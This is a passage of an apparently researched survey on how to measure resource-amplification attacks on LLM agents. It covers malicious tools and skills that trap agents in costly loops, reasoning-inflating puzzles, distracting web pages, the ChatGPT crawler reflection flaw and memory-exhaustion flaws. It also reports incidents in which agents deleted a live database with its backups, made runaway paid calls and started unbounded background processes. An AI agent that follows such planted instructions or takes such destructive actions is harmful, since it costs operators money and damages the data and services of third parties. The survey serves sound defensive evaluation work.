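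In the ten-call session with P = 1,000, the input costs about half a cent at full price, 13 times the input cost of the baseline run. If the provider caches everything it has already processed, only 5,500 of the 32,500 input tokens are new, and the factor falls to 9.5 at Groq's prices and 5.1 at Mistral's. Real savings depend on how much the provider caches. In the tests, caching halved the cost on Mistral but saved less than 1 per cent on Groq, which served only 2 per cent of the input from its cache.

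Energy and time are closer to what the owner of the hardware loses, and they can rank attacks differently than token counts do. Zhou and colleagues reported a token factor of 658 and an energy factor of 535 for Mistral Large on one task collection. For Llama 3.3 on the other collection, the token factor was 315 but the energy factor was 561. But both energy and time depend on the machine and on what else is running, so another team may not get the same result from the same trace.

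The simplest measure is the number of times the agent goes through its loop. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make an agent act as if its task were unfinished, and divides the number of steps under attack by the number in a normal run. Steps can be counted even when tools are simulated, as they were in *LoopTrap* to keep broken web pages and other outside disturbances from affecting the results. But a late step usually uses more tokens than an early one, because the input has grown. If an attack raises the number of calls from two to ten, steps increase fivefold, but by the formula for total input, the increase in tokens can be anywhere from fivefold, if the tool results are negligible, to 45-fold, if they make up nearly all the input. *LoopTrap* reports similar average ratios for the two measures, 3.57 for steps and 3.93 for tokens.

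| Measure | Top | Bottom | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-token ratio (Zhou and colleagues) | Output tokens under attack | Output tokens in a baseline run | How much more the model writes than usual |
| Total-token ratio (Zheng and Chen) | Input and output tokens under attack | Mean of three baseline runs | How much more the model processes than usual |
| Step amplification (Xu and colleagues) | Steps under attack | Steps in a baseline run | How much longer the agent keeps going |
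| CAF (Zhang and colleagues) | All input tokens in the session | Input tokens of the first call | How far the session outgrows its start |
| Amplification ratio (Liu and colleagues) | Reasoning and answer tokens | Prompt tokens | How much the model writes per token sent |
| Listed-price exposure (Zhang and colleagues) | Dollars | None | What the session costs at full price |

### How far the network comparison holds

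The basic idea of the network measure carries over well to agents, and so do two of its weaknesses. Very short inputs inflate the factor, as Rossow's one-byte CharGen request did. A loop also has no natural end, so the experiment's limits help determine the result. Zhou and colleagues capped each response at 16,384 tokens and apparently allowed about six tool calls per query, for a maximum of roughly 98,000 output tokens. Their attacks produced between 58 and 92 per cent of that maximum. With other limits, the same attacks would probably have had different factors.

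Unlike most servers, an agent can respond very differently to the same input. Zhang and colleagues ran one attack 11 times on Llama 3.3. The median CAF was 1, meaning the session ended after a single call, and the highest was about 2,436. The standard deviation was roughly three times the mean. An evaluator who tried this attack once would more likely than not conclude that it does nothing, and one who reported only the highest result would mislead readers just as much. Xu and colleagues repeated each combination of task and attack five times, and Liu and colleagues sent each prompt three times. Zheng and Chen repeated the baseline but ran each version of an attack only once while searching for the best one.

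That search matters because Zheng and Chen report the highest factor they found for each task, after trying 15 versions of the malicious skill and then five more. The highest of 20 varying results will usually be well above the average, even if all the versions are equally effective. They partly tested for this. With GPT-5.5, the average of the best factors was 4.06 after the first 15 versions. It rose to 5.79 with five more versions written without feedback from earlier runs, and to 6.01 with five written using feedback. So most of the improvement for this model came from trying more versions. The reported factors are worst cases for a given number of attempts, and another team that made more attempts would probably find higher ones.

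The attempts also cost the attacker money, which none of these ratios includes. Liu and colleagues trained a separate model to write their prompts, and Zhou and colleagues ran an automated search for theirs. Rossow's BAF also leaves out preparation, such as scanning the internet for servers, but an attacker can use one list of servers against any number of victims, whereas Zheng and Chen prepared a new malicious skill for every task. Suppose an attacker spends $40 on 20 trial runs at $2 each, and the finished skill adds $5.20 to the victim's bill each time an agent uses it. The damage exceeds the attacker's spending only from the eighth use. If an agent uses the skill once, the attacker loses more money than the victim, despite a factor of about 26.

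Finally, tokens are a less uniform unit than bytes. A byte is the same size on every network, but each family of models divides text into tokens differently, so the same prompt can be 50 tokens for one model and 60 for another. Liu and colleagues counted prompt tokens with each model's own method. For the shortest prompts, dividing average output by average input over all samples gives a ratio of 287, while calculating a ratio for each model and averaging those gives 302. Prices vary far more than token counts. At the Mistral prices above, an output token costs 4 times as much as a new input token and 40 times as much as a cached one, so two attacks with the same token factor can cost the operator very different amounts.

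## Tokens, time and money: what the experiments found

Before agents were common, researchers looked for inputs that made neural networks compute for longer, and later for prompts that made a language model write far too much in one response. Providers limit the length of a response, which limits how much such a prompt can trigger. In the same line of work, Liu and colleagues used puzzles to attack reasoning models. They tested the puzzles on ten models, including three commercial ones (Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3).

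The most effective set of puzzles triggered 18,759 tokens of output on average, compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions and 4,267 for harder everyday questions. Problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, which were not written as an attack, triggered 11,926. A student who pastes in practice problems can therefore trigger nearly two thirds as much output as an attacker. Output also varied widely between models. On the same puzzles, Kimi-K2, which does not write out its reasoning first, produced 2,688 tokens, while MiniMax-M2, which does, produced 30,924.

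Liu and colleagues also simulated a provider with 10 per cent malicious traffic and a limit of about 32,000 tokens per response. The malicious requests took 64.3 per cent of the computing time and roughly halved the throughput for everyone else. Each malicious request must therefore have used about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary one, which matches the ratio between the puzzles and the simple factual questions. If the ordinary traffic were as demanding as the harder everyday questions, the malicious requests would, by the same arithmetic, take only about a third of the computing time.

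ThinkTrap, a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, also searches for prompts that cause very long outputs. According to Zhang and colleagues, the study obtained these outputs from commercial services but measured the loss of throughput on a server that the researchers controlled. Outsiders can count the tokens a commercial service returns but can't see what happens to its other customers.

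### Tokens: malicious tools

An agent can make many calls for one task, so a limit on each response does not limit the total. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect using 261 requests from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, two public collections of tasks for testing tool use. They ran the requests on six models in a simulated agent whose tools returned fixed placeholder results. The malicious version of each tool stretched the exchange over several wordy calls before returning the same result as the original.

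The table shows six of the twelve combinations of model and task collection. The last column shows how much speed a harmless workload on the same machine lost during the attack.

| Model and tasks | Output tokens, no attack | Output tokens, attack | Factor | Loss of speed for the other workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 39% |
| Llama 3.3, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 53% |
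| GLM-4.5-Air, BFCL | 389 | 67,656 | 174 | 35% |
| Seed-32B, BFCL | 950 | 90,298 | 95 | 62% |
| Qwen-3-32B, BFCL | 770 | 67,585 | 88 | 66% |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | 65% |

Because the baselines differ so much, the combination with the highest factor used the fewest tokens under attack of all twelve. Llama 3.3 on ToolBench used 43 per cent more tokens than that combination, but its factor was less than half as high. The factor is also a poor guide to the harm done to other users. The attack on Qwen-3-32B slowed the neighbouring workload far more than the attack on Mistral Large did, although Qwen's factor was much lower.

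The attacks increased energy use by about 100 to 560 times. For Llama 3.3 on ToolBench, it rose from 5.6 watt-hours to about 3,160. These figures are apparently totals for all 261 tasks, which would mean about 12 watt-hours per task under attack. The attacks also filled 35 to 74 per cent of the GPU memory that holds the text of ongoing requests, compared with less than 1 per cent normally. This probably explains much of the slowdown, since a server with little free memory can handle fewer requests at once.

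Zhou and colleagues also ran other attacks on the same agents, which helps show where the increase comes from. An attack from earlier research on single calls, which places a distracting problem in the user's request, led to at most 13,053 output tokens. Repeating it over six tool calls raised the maximum only to 15,426. Malicious tools with hand-written instructions, without the automated search, led to between 32,853 and 71,032 tokens. For Mistral Large on BFCL, the hand-written version would already have a factor of about 436. So most of the increase came from moving the attack into the tool, and the search made it larger and more reliable.

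The agents usually still completed their tasks under attack. Without an attack, they succeeded in 84 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and collection. Under attack, 76 to 96 per cent of runs were both drawn out and correct. The widest gap between the two rates was 19 percentage points, so the attack harmed the results in some cases, although part of the gap may come from correct runs that did not become long.

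Correct answers are less common when the malicious tools never let the agent finish. For *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 simple tools whose descriptions and results send an agent from one tool to the next in a loop. They added these to the 44 ordinary tools of Qwen-Code, a programming agent, and gave it seven problems that all five models tested could normally solve. They counted input and output tokens together and ran each configuration five times.

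Average token consumption rose by factors ranging from 5.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 142.4 for MiniMax-M2. Here too, the model with the highest factor did not use the most tokens. MiniMax-M2 went from 45,900 tokens to 6.5 million. GLM-4.6 had a factor of 101.3 but used 33.8 million tokens, about five times as many as MiniMax-M2, in less than half the time.

About half of GLM-4.6's total came from one of the seven problems, on which it used 123 million tokens, 971 times the normal amount. At 15 cents per million, the price of new input on Mistral Small 4, that would cost about $18, ignoring discounts for cached input and the higher price of output. Lee and colleagues cut off extreme runs like this one when the runs exhausted their budgets, and the agent returned nothing. The 971 figure therefore depends on the limits, which in these tests were 1,000 turns per session and 20 successive tool calls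 per turn.

They also tested a simpler general-purpose agent with 100 ordinary tools, where the factor reached at most 14.6. On difficult science questions, accuracy barely changed even when token use rose nearly elevenfold, but on programming exercises, three models' accuracy fell below 10 per cent. An operator who monitors only answer quality would miss the attack on the science questions but quickly notice it on the programming exercises.

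A test that includes only malicious tools can underestimate how many tokens an attack uses. On the science questions, GLM-4.7 used 6.1 times its normal number of tokens when it had only the 14 malicious tools, but 10.8 times when it also had the 100 ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues saw comparable or higher factors with the mixed set in most combinations of model and task. They suggest that ordinary calls break up the repetition and add material that the agent has to process again, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

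### Time: delayed answers

Delay matters more than token count to a customer waiting for an answer. In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) led agents to a web page containing a demanding problem unrelated to the task. The agents worked on the problem before returning to the user's request. The researchers tested three kinds of agent, for online shopping, email and operating a computer, each with three models.

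Tasks that normally took 17 to 38 seconds took 170 to 360 seconds, roughly 9 to 11 times as long. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of normal and was slightly higher in most cases. The agents displayed 5.1 to 10.8 times as many reasoning tokens. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, the delay grew almost twice as much as the token count, so an estimate of the delay based on these tokens would have been much too low.

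These results apply only once the agent has opened the page, and GPT-3.5 Turbo often did not open it. The best method got the GPT-3.5 Turbo shopping agent to open the page in 58 per cent of attempts, and the agent then started on the problem in 82 per cent of cases. Multiplying the two rates, as Li and colleagues suggest, gives an overall success rate of about 48 per cent. If the remaining runs take the normal 18 seconds, the average task takes about 5 times as long as usual, compared with the more than 9 times reported for this agent.

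### Money: sessions on commercial services

Zhang and colleagues ran small test agents on commercial providers' models and used the token counts the providers reported. The attacker controlled one tool, which returned bulky but plausible results and gave the agent a reason to call it again. The 243 sessions covered six model families and included some harmless sessions for comparison. The highest Cost Amplification Factor (CAF), the total input divided by the first input, was 14,293.

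The amounts of money were much less dramatic. Zhang and colleagues could apply a listed price to 78 sessions, 69 with attacks and 9 without, from a slightly larger set. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, about 136 times the 2.5 cents for the most expensive harmless session. The median attack cost 71.5 cents, about 51 times the harmless median of 1.4 cents. Of the 69 attacks, 51 cost more than 10 cents, the spending limit in the study's middle setting. These ratios compare different mixes of models and tasks, so they are not amplification factors for any one task.

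Losing a few dollars once matters little to most companies, but a popular tool could reach many agents, and the operator pays each time. At the median price, 10,000 affected sessions would cost about $7,150, compared with $140 for the same number of harmless ones.

The cost depended heavily on how many turns a session lasted, where a turn is one pass through the agent's loop. Late turns cost the most because the history has grown by then. Across 24 combinations of model family and attack, the average CAF correlated with both the number of turns (0.79) and the number of tool calls (0.81).

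On Llama 3.3, the most direct attack sent large results from the start, and all nine sessions ended within two turns, with an average CAF of 22.6. An attack that began with small results and increased them later had an average CAF of 385.7 because the agent kept going. On GPT-4o, the direct attack had a median CAF of 5,778, so the attacks can rank differently on another model.

Zhang and colleagues also took 44 recorded attacks and recalculated the totals as if the sessions had stopped after two, three or four turns. The average CAF of the more susceptible model families was about four times that of the others in the full recordings, but only about 1.5 times in the shortened ones. Most of the difference arose later in the sessions.

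The correlation needs cautious interpretation because every extra call raises CAF by definition. The analysis also doesn't explain why one model keeps calling a tool when another stops. It does show that a single bulky result is less of a problem by itself than when an agent keeps it and continues for many turns.

### Keeping, dropping or compressing the history

The host could remove old results to avoid the cost of carrying them along. Zhang and colleagues tested three policies on the services Groq and Mistral. The host kept every earlier result in full, replaced earlier results with a short note of where they came from, or replaced them with a brief summary of the facts. Ordinary software wrote the summaries, so they required no extra model calls.

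The experiment used two versions of each of 12 tasks. In one version, the tool repeated the important facts in every result, so the agent didn't need the earlier results. In the other, each result contained a different record that the agent needed at the end. Testing both versions on two services under three policies took 144 sessions. The agent started afresh in each session, so a change in the history could also change what it did next.

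In the tasks with repeated facts, keeping everything cost more than dropping old results, by 35.9 per cent on Mistral and 22.3 per cent on Groq. Compared with using summaries, it cost 30.0 per cent more on Mistral and 21.2 per cent more on Groq. The typical difference was only about a hundredth of a cent per session. Input tokens rose more than cost did, by 33 to 46 per cent, because providers charge less for cached input and also charge for output.

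Dropping the history kept costs low, but the agent then completed only 2 of 12 tasks on each service when the tasks required old records. When the host kept summaries instead, the agent completed 10 on one service and 11 on the other, about as many as with the full history. Summaries therefore kept most of the benefit of memory at a lower cost, at least in tasks where software could pick out the relevant facts.

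An increase of 21 to 36 per cent is compatible with a CAF in the thousands because the two figures have different reference quantities and the effect of keeping history grows with the length of the session. Suppose again that the first input has 1,000 tokens and each result adds 500. Over four calls, a host that keeps everything processes 7,000 input tokens, while one that keeps only the latest result processes 5,500, so keeping everything adds 27 per cent. Over ten calls, the totals are 32,500 and 14,500, an increase of 124 per cent. The experiment shows that keeping history raises the bill, but its percentages would not hold for much longer sessions.

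### A complete agent with a real price list

*Clawdrain* (Dong et al., 2026) tested a malicious skill in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers. The skill makes the agent go through a lengthy checking procedure before giving an ordinary answer. The experiments used a complete installation, with its normal instructions, tools and skills, connected to three commercial models. They covered three strengths of the attack.

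According to Zhang and colleagues, the first version of the paper reported that token use increased 6 to 7 times, and about 9 times in a configuration where the attack failed. The current version reports that input tokens increased 2.74 to 16.40 times. The table compares a normal request with the strongest attack.

| Model | Input tokens, normal | Input tokens, attack | Input factor | Output factor | Cost, normal | Cost, attack |
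|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 | 4.8 | $0.019 | $0.286 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 | 5.1 | $0.008 | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 | 15.5 | $0.187 | $1.011 |

Gemini had the highest amplification factor for input tokens, but Claude had the highest for output tokens and cost the most. The attack on Claude used only twice as many input tokens as the attack on DeepSeek but cost about 45 times as much, because Claude's prices are much higher. A normal request to Claude cost more than a request to Gemini under the middle strength of attack (12 cents).

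Claude's most expensive run also failed to return the expected answer. The history had grown so long that OpenClaw replaced it with a shorter version, so Dong and colleagues had to estimate the total by combining token counts from before and after the replacement. Counting only successful attacks would have excluded this run, which cost more than any other in the study.

The dollar figures are upper bounds, because Dong and colleagues calculated costs as if all input were billed at full price. In the strongest attacks, more than 90 per cent of the input came from the providers' caches. For DeepSeek, uncached input grew only about 1.5 times, from 5,076 tokens to 7,719, while cached input tripled.

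The comparison with normal requests also leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. Dong and colleagues divide the median under attack by the median for ordinary requests to the same model and describe the result as an increase over typical use. When they compare one attacked Gemini run directly with a matching run without the attack, the factor is 8.89, not 16.40. The attacked run took 56 seconds longer and used nine more model calls.

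### Why the factors cannot be ranked

The table shows why the attack with the highest number across the studies is not necessarily the most dangerous.

| Study | What the factor counts | Reference quantity | Factor | Kind of result | Largest amount reported with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Output tokens | Prompt tokens | 287 | Average over all samples | 17,096 tokens |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens | Same tasks, no attack | 66–658 | Ratio of averages over 203 or 261 tasks | 90,298 tokens |
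| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens | First input of the session | Up to 14,293 | Single worst session | $3.40 |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen-Code | Input and output tokens | Same problems, no malicious tools | 5.5–142.4 | Averages over seven problems | 33.8 million tokens |
| Dong and colleagues | Input tokens | Normal requests | 2.7–16.4 | Ratio of medians | 310,394 tokens, $1.01 |
| Li and colleagues | Displayed reasoning tokens | Same agent, no attack | 5.1–10.8 | Averages once the page is open | 360 seconds |

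Zhang and colleagues report by far the highest amplification factor. The programming agent that Lee and colleagues tested used by far the most tokens, hundreds of times as many as the agents that Zhou and colleagues tested, even though its highest factor was less than a quarter of theirs. Even the token comparison isn't quite fair, since one count includes input and the other doesn't.

The results also differ in how much data they summarize. The figure of 14,293 comes from one session out of 243, while 658 comes from averages over 203 tasks. Lee and colleagues' figure of 971 is more like the 14,293 because it comes from a single problem, their worst, but it is measured against a normal run rather than the first input.

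Normal use also varies. Zhou and colleagues' single-tool tasks start from a very low baseline, whereas a normal OpenClaw request uses at least 13,000 input tokens because the host adds lengthy standing instructions and descriptions of every active skill to each call.

Some comparisons within a single paper are sound. Zhou and colleagues tested their hand-written and optimized tools with the same models, tasks, limits and formula, so the difference in results reflects the attacks. Dong and colleagues' three attack strengths can be compared on each model for the same reason. To compare attacks from different papers, an evaluator would have to run them on the same agent and tasks, with the same limits and prices.

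### Simulated agents and live deployments

The studies differ most clearly in how much output the attacks produced. The attacks by Zhou and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues both make an agent produce a lot of tedious text over several calls. The models wrote between 57,255 and 90,298 tokens per task in the simulated agent, but between 567 and 5,333 in OpenClaw.

Much of the difference probably comes from OpenClaw's access to a command line. Gemini began by writing some of the required text itself, then wrote a short script to produce the rest. DeepSeek used a script from early on, so its total input stayed at about 150,000 tokens at all three attack strengths, although the strongest attack demanded far more text than the weakest. Even with scripts, the agents had to coordinate the calls and process the growing history, so the attack continued to cost money. The models and the amount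 of text demanded also differed between the studies, so scripting may not account for the whole gap.

A simulator without a command line would miss this behaviour and could overstate the output. It could also understate the input if it has short instructions and only one tool. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ in production systems and in longer tasks with several tools. In a live installation, the host also tries to recover from errors and shortens long histories, and both affected Claude's most expensive run.

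Simulators have advantages that a live test can't easily match. Zhou and colleagues controlled the machine, so they could measure its energy and memory use and the slowdown of another workload. A customer of a commercial service sees only tokens, time and price. With fixed tool results, a broken website can't be mistaken for an effect of the attack, and the test doesn't burden anyone outside the experiment.

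The last point limits which systems researchers test. Lee and colleagues used only models they could run on their own hardware, because causing loops on commercial services could violate the providers' terms. Dong and colleagues used commercial services, but they used their own accounts, kept sessions short and monitored the bill. They also turned off OpenClaw's scheduled skills, which in normal use could repeat the attack many times with nobody present.

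Live agents can also keep using resources after a session seems to be over. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system, found that they readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition. A token count for the original conversation would not include whatever those processes used later.

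## Actions and requests that one input sets off

To measure an attack's effects outside the model, an evaluator has to count events: tool calls, web requests, files, messages and changes to data. Tokens and dollars measure what the attack costs the operator, but they are a poor guide to what the agent did, because a command that deletes a database can be as short as one that lists its contents.

Tool calls are the easiest to count because the host records them in the trace, but their number can differ greatly from the number of outside events they cause. Some calls fail, and others return a stored answer without contacting an outside system. A call can also run a script, which is how the OpenClaw agents produced text, and a script can send a thousand requests at once. It is usually better to count effects at the system that receives them.

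| Effect | Where to count it | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The host's trace | One call can run a script that takes thousands of actions |
| Web requests | The receiving server's log, or the agent's outgoing connection | Loading one page can take dozens of requests |
| Files | A comparison of the disk before and after the run | It misses files that the agent created and then deleted |
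| Messages | The mail or chat service's log | One message can have thousands of recipients |
| Changes to data | The database's log | One command can change every row |

Two ratios follow from these counts. The first is Rossow's packet amplification factor with requests in place of packets, and the second compares an attack with normal work:

request ratio = requests that reach the victim ÷ requests the attacker sends

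action ratio = actions under attack ÷ actions in a baseline run

The action ratio is undefined for any action an agent never takes in normal use. If the baseline run contains no deletions, one deletion under attack gives 1 ÷ 0, so an evaluator has to report the number of deletions instead.

### Why raw counts mislead

According to Delafosse's *How an AI Coding Agent Triggered a Recursive Deletion Disaster*, a programming agent at PocketOS deleted the company's live database and all its backups in 2026 with a single call that took about nine seconds. A thousand unnecessary searches would have done much less harm but scored a thousand times higher in a count of calls.

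Adding all actions together hides rare events such as a deletion. Suppose a normal run has 10 searches and no deletions. One attack causes 1,000 searches and a deletion, so its action ratio is about 100. Another causes 10 searches and a deletion, for a ratio of 1.1, which looks like an ordinary run. If the evaluator counts deletions separately, they will find one in each attack and none in the normal run.

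Recorded attacks also suggest that a count of calls can miss the damage. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) analysed 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public test collections. Runs with a malicious instruction averaged 3.5 calls, compared with 7.2 for harmless runs. Most of the harmless runs came from a different collection with different tasks, so the difference doesn't show that attacks shorten runs. But an attacker who needs only one wrong action has no reason to prolong a run, so the number of calls may not rise.

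### Reversible and irreversible actions

Waghmare and Sufi propose sorting actions into five classes by what it would take to undo them. They assigned a class to each of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading from a database | 333 (62.1%) |
| Restorable | The agent or its user can put back the exact earlier state | Saving a version of a program's code | 31 (5.8%) |
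| Compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | Creating a database table | 18 (3.4%) |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab with unsaved text | 39 (7.3%) |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending content to outsiders | 115 (21.5%) |

The labels are drafts written with AI help, and the share of irreversible tools is uncertain. One of the two researchers reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft label, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The reviewer called 65 tools irreversible, compared with at most 34 in the drafts. Some of the disagreement was about whether to assume that an outsider had already noticed a change. Two evaluators could therefore get different irreversible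 counts from the same trace unless they publish their rules.

An action can be irreversible even if it has an undo command. According to Waghmare and Sufi, the earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a complete record of it, the agent has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message, for example, does not help someone who has already read it and acted on it.

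Restoring a complete backup can erase work that other people did after it was saved. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, someone else added to it, and the researchers restored the saved copy. This erased the later work in all four versions of the test. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later work when it was in a separate paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. A reversible action may become irreversible within a day, so an evaluator needs to state when the recovery takes place and who carries it out.

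A tool's name is not enough to classify it either. In tests, text typed into a simple box reappeared when Chromium or Firefox reopened a closed tab, but not when Safari did. Text typed into a more elaborate editor was lost in all three browsers.

Classes are coarse, and an evaluator could instead give partial credit. *POLAR* (2026), a system that checks tool calls before an agent makes them, scores an action from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse receives a preset weight, w<sub>a</sub>. If a later action can only make up for part of the effect, the score is lower:

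score = w<sub>a</sub> × (1 − w<sub>loss</sub>)

With a weight of 1 and a loss of 0.3, the score is 0.7. Actions that permanently use something up or have side effects outside the system score 0. The scores can be used to add up losses over a sequence of actions, but the total depends on the chosen weights. Separate counts of reversible and irreversible actions are easier for another team to check.

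Both approaches still need a separate judgement of severity. An email to a stranger can't be undone but usually does little harm, while a mistaken payment can be refundable and still leave a company unable to pay its staff that week. A class also describes only a single call. Waghmare and Sufi put fetching a web page in the "no effect" class, which is reasonable for one fetch but not for thousands directed at one website.

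### The ChatGPT crawler flaw

In January 2025, the German security researcher Benjamin Flesch disclosed a flaw in ChatGPT's crawler, the software that fetches web pages for ChatGPT. The AI Incident Database (2025) reproduces his advisory. One part of the system accepted a list of links and fetched every one. It did not limit the list's length or check for links that led to the same place, so one request to OpenAI could cause many requests to an outside website.

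This is the clearest published case of an AI system acting as a reflector. The victim's log would show the crawler's IP addresses instead of the attacker's. The attacker didn't need to forge an address because the links pointed to the victim.

Flesch's demonstration used a list of 50 links, which gives a request ratio of 50. The advisory includes four log entries from three of the crawler's addresses. These entries support his account of the reflection, but they are too few to confirm the total. They also show the date but not the time, so a reader can't check his statement that many connections arrived within the same second.

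The larger numbers are inferences. Flesch wrote that a single request could carry "many thousands" of links, which would give a ratio in the thousands, but he published no test of that size. He also wrote that the connections might overwhelm a website, but he didn't show one failing. CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites* goes further and describes the demonstration as proof that the flaw could overload a local machine. Several thousand simultaneous requests are routine for a large news outlet but could stop a small shop's server.

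A request ratio is not comparable to Rossow's bandwidth factor. Suppose each link adds 50 bytes to the attacker's request and causes a 500-byte request to the victim. Ignoring the fixed part of the attacker's message, the two ratios behave differently as the list grows:

| Links in the list | Attacker sends | Victim receives | Request ratio | Byte ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 bytes | 25,000 bytes | 50 | 10 |
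| 5,000 | 250,000 bytes | 2,500,000 bytes | 5,000 | 10 |

The request ratio rises a hundredfold while the byte ratio stays the same. For a website, the number of requests is probably the better measure of load, because the server has to do some work to answer each one. The byte ratio better indicates how much the attacker has to send.

In Flesch's account, the software fetched every link automatically, without a language model deciding whether to continue. The ratio was therefore as predictable as a network server's, and the flaw doesn't show how agents behave. An agent with a web tool might stop after three pages or load the same page hundreds of times. Flesch later reported that OpenAI had disabled the affected part of the system and that his demonstration no longer worked. CyberScoop says this followed press coverage of the flaw.

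### Agents that run out of memory or disk space

An agent that downloads files and remembers conversations can also exhaust the server it runs on. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) looks for this weakness in 20 widely used open-source agents. The victims are the operator and the agent's other users, so these attacks involve no reflection.

The testing tool, AgentDoS, first analysed each agent's source code for operations that store data in memory or on disk. It selected the 2,025 that a user's request might influence and that had no visible size limit. In about 77 per cent of these, the agent released the data after a single exchange. In 14 per cent it kept the data until the conversation ended, and in 9 per cent it never released the data. Many of the files that agents kept indefinitely were downloads that the program never deleted.

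AgentDoS then used a language model to write requests, ran them on the agent, and revised them according to how much of the server they used up:

share used = (peak or final use − use at the start) ÷ total capacity × 100

The tool used peak memory use for data that the agent soon releases and final memory use for data that it keeps. For example, if memory use on a 4-gigabyte server starts at 1 gigabyte, peaks at 3 and ends at 1.2, the peak measure is 50 and the final measure is 5. The reference quantity is the machine's total memory, so the same peak would score about 3 on a server with 64 gigabytes.

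AgentDoS flagged a flaw if the agent stopped responding during one of the storing operations. The researchers reviewed every report by hand and confirmed all 36 flaws, which affected 16 of the 20 agents. AutoGPT had seven and AgentScope six. At publication, 15 had entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Some agents failed after one request, others only after data had built up over many exchanges.

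This test shows that a limit is missing, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is. Luo and colleagues gave each agent the minimum hardware it needed, with a default of 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 gigabytes of disk space. A larger server would have lasted longer with the same flaw. They also stopped testing each operation after 20 minutes, which excluded flaws that would take a day of continuous use to cause a failure.

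A byte ratio would not help much here, because the free space on the disk matters much more than the length of the request. AutoGPT's developers responded to one of the reports by limiting each download to 100 megabytes. If a 100-byte request leads to a download of that size, the download is a million times as large as the request, but most servers can store it without difficulty.

There are probably more flaws than the 36 AgentDoS found. Luo and colleagues examined a random sample of 103 operations that the tool had not flagged and found two real flaws. They calculate that AgentDoS found 36 of 38 flaws, or 94.7 per cent. But the sample covered only about 5 per cent of the operations. If the rest contained flaws at the same rate, AgentDoS missed nearly 40 and found only about half of the total. An estimate based on two cases is very rough, but 94.7 per cent is almost certainly too high.

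Flaws whose effects build up over time also make it hard to say what one input caused. If earlier requests have nearly filled the disk, the request that crashes the agent may be a small one from an innocent user. An evaluator who attributes the whole failure to that request would calculate a very large factor for the wrong input. The denominator should instead include every request that contributed, and the evaluator should measure what each one left behind.

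### Repeated and irrelevant actions

Before AgentDoS, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) presented in *Breaking Agents* what they believed was the first attack aimed at disrupting an agent's normal functioning. They tried to cause two kinds of malfunction. In one, the agent repeats an action until it reaches the host's limit on steps. In the other, it takes an action that is harmless in itself but irrelevant to the task. For example, a single email to a particular address does no damage, but the emails become spam if the agent sends one in response to every input.

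In several scenarios, the attacks made agents fail to complete their tasks more than 80 per cent of the time. Malicious instructions that made an agent repeat itself worked best, particularly when placed in the user's own input. Agents with more tools were not clearly more vulnerable. Zhang, Tan and colleagues also asked language models to check for the attacks, but the models of the time often missed them because the actions looked ordinary. In further tests, one compromised agent disrupted others.

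A failure rate, like a success rate, doesn't measure the size of the effect. A loop of 10 steps and a loop of 1,000 steps each count as one failed task.

In the paper's subtitle, "malfunction amplification" means making an agent's existing faults more frequent. An evaluator could express that as the failure rate under attack divided by the normal failure rate, but this ratio would make the least reliable agents appear to resist the attack best. No agent can fail at more than 100 per cent of its tasks, so the ratio can't exceed 5 for an agent that normally fails at 20 per cent of them, or 2 for one that fails at half. Zhang, Tan and colleagues mention early agents that completed only about 14 per cent of their tasks, and for those the maximum would be less than 1.2.

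### A runaway agent without an attacker

Faults can also produce very large effects without an attack. A financial company gave an agent permission to read and change its billing databases so that it could resolve discrepancies in the company's accounts. The agent came across a damaged entry, and its formatting tool failed on it. The agent kept trying to correct the problem and made more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. It also disrupted live transactions.

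The case comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a Google Cloud report. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the report for the news site Help Net Security, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes the agent's failure in detail.

The figures imply at least four calls per second, at an average cost of roughly $3.30 per call. An average call therefore cost about as much as the most expensive complete session in the research on persistent tool results ($3.40). The same number of calls would have seemed less alarming if the services had been cheaper, and the dollar total would not have reflected the disrupted transactions at any price.

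An operator can see an agent's calls sooner than their cost. On Amazon's cloud service, the activity log records a call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later, according to InfoQ (2026). At 250 calls per minute, the accounting agent would have made about 2,500 calls and run up $8,300 in charges if an operator had noticed it after ten minutes, compared with the full $50,000 if the operator had waited for the next day's bill.

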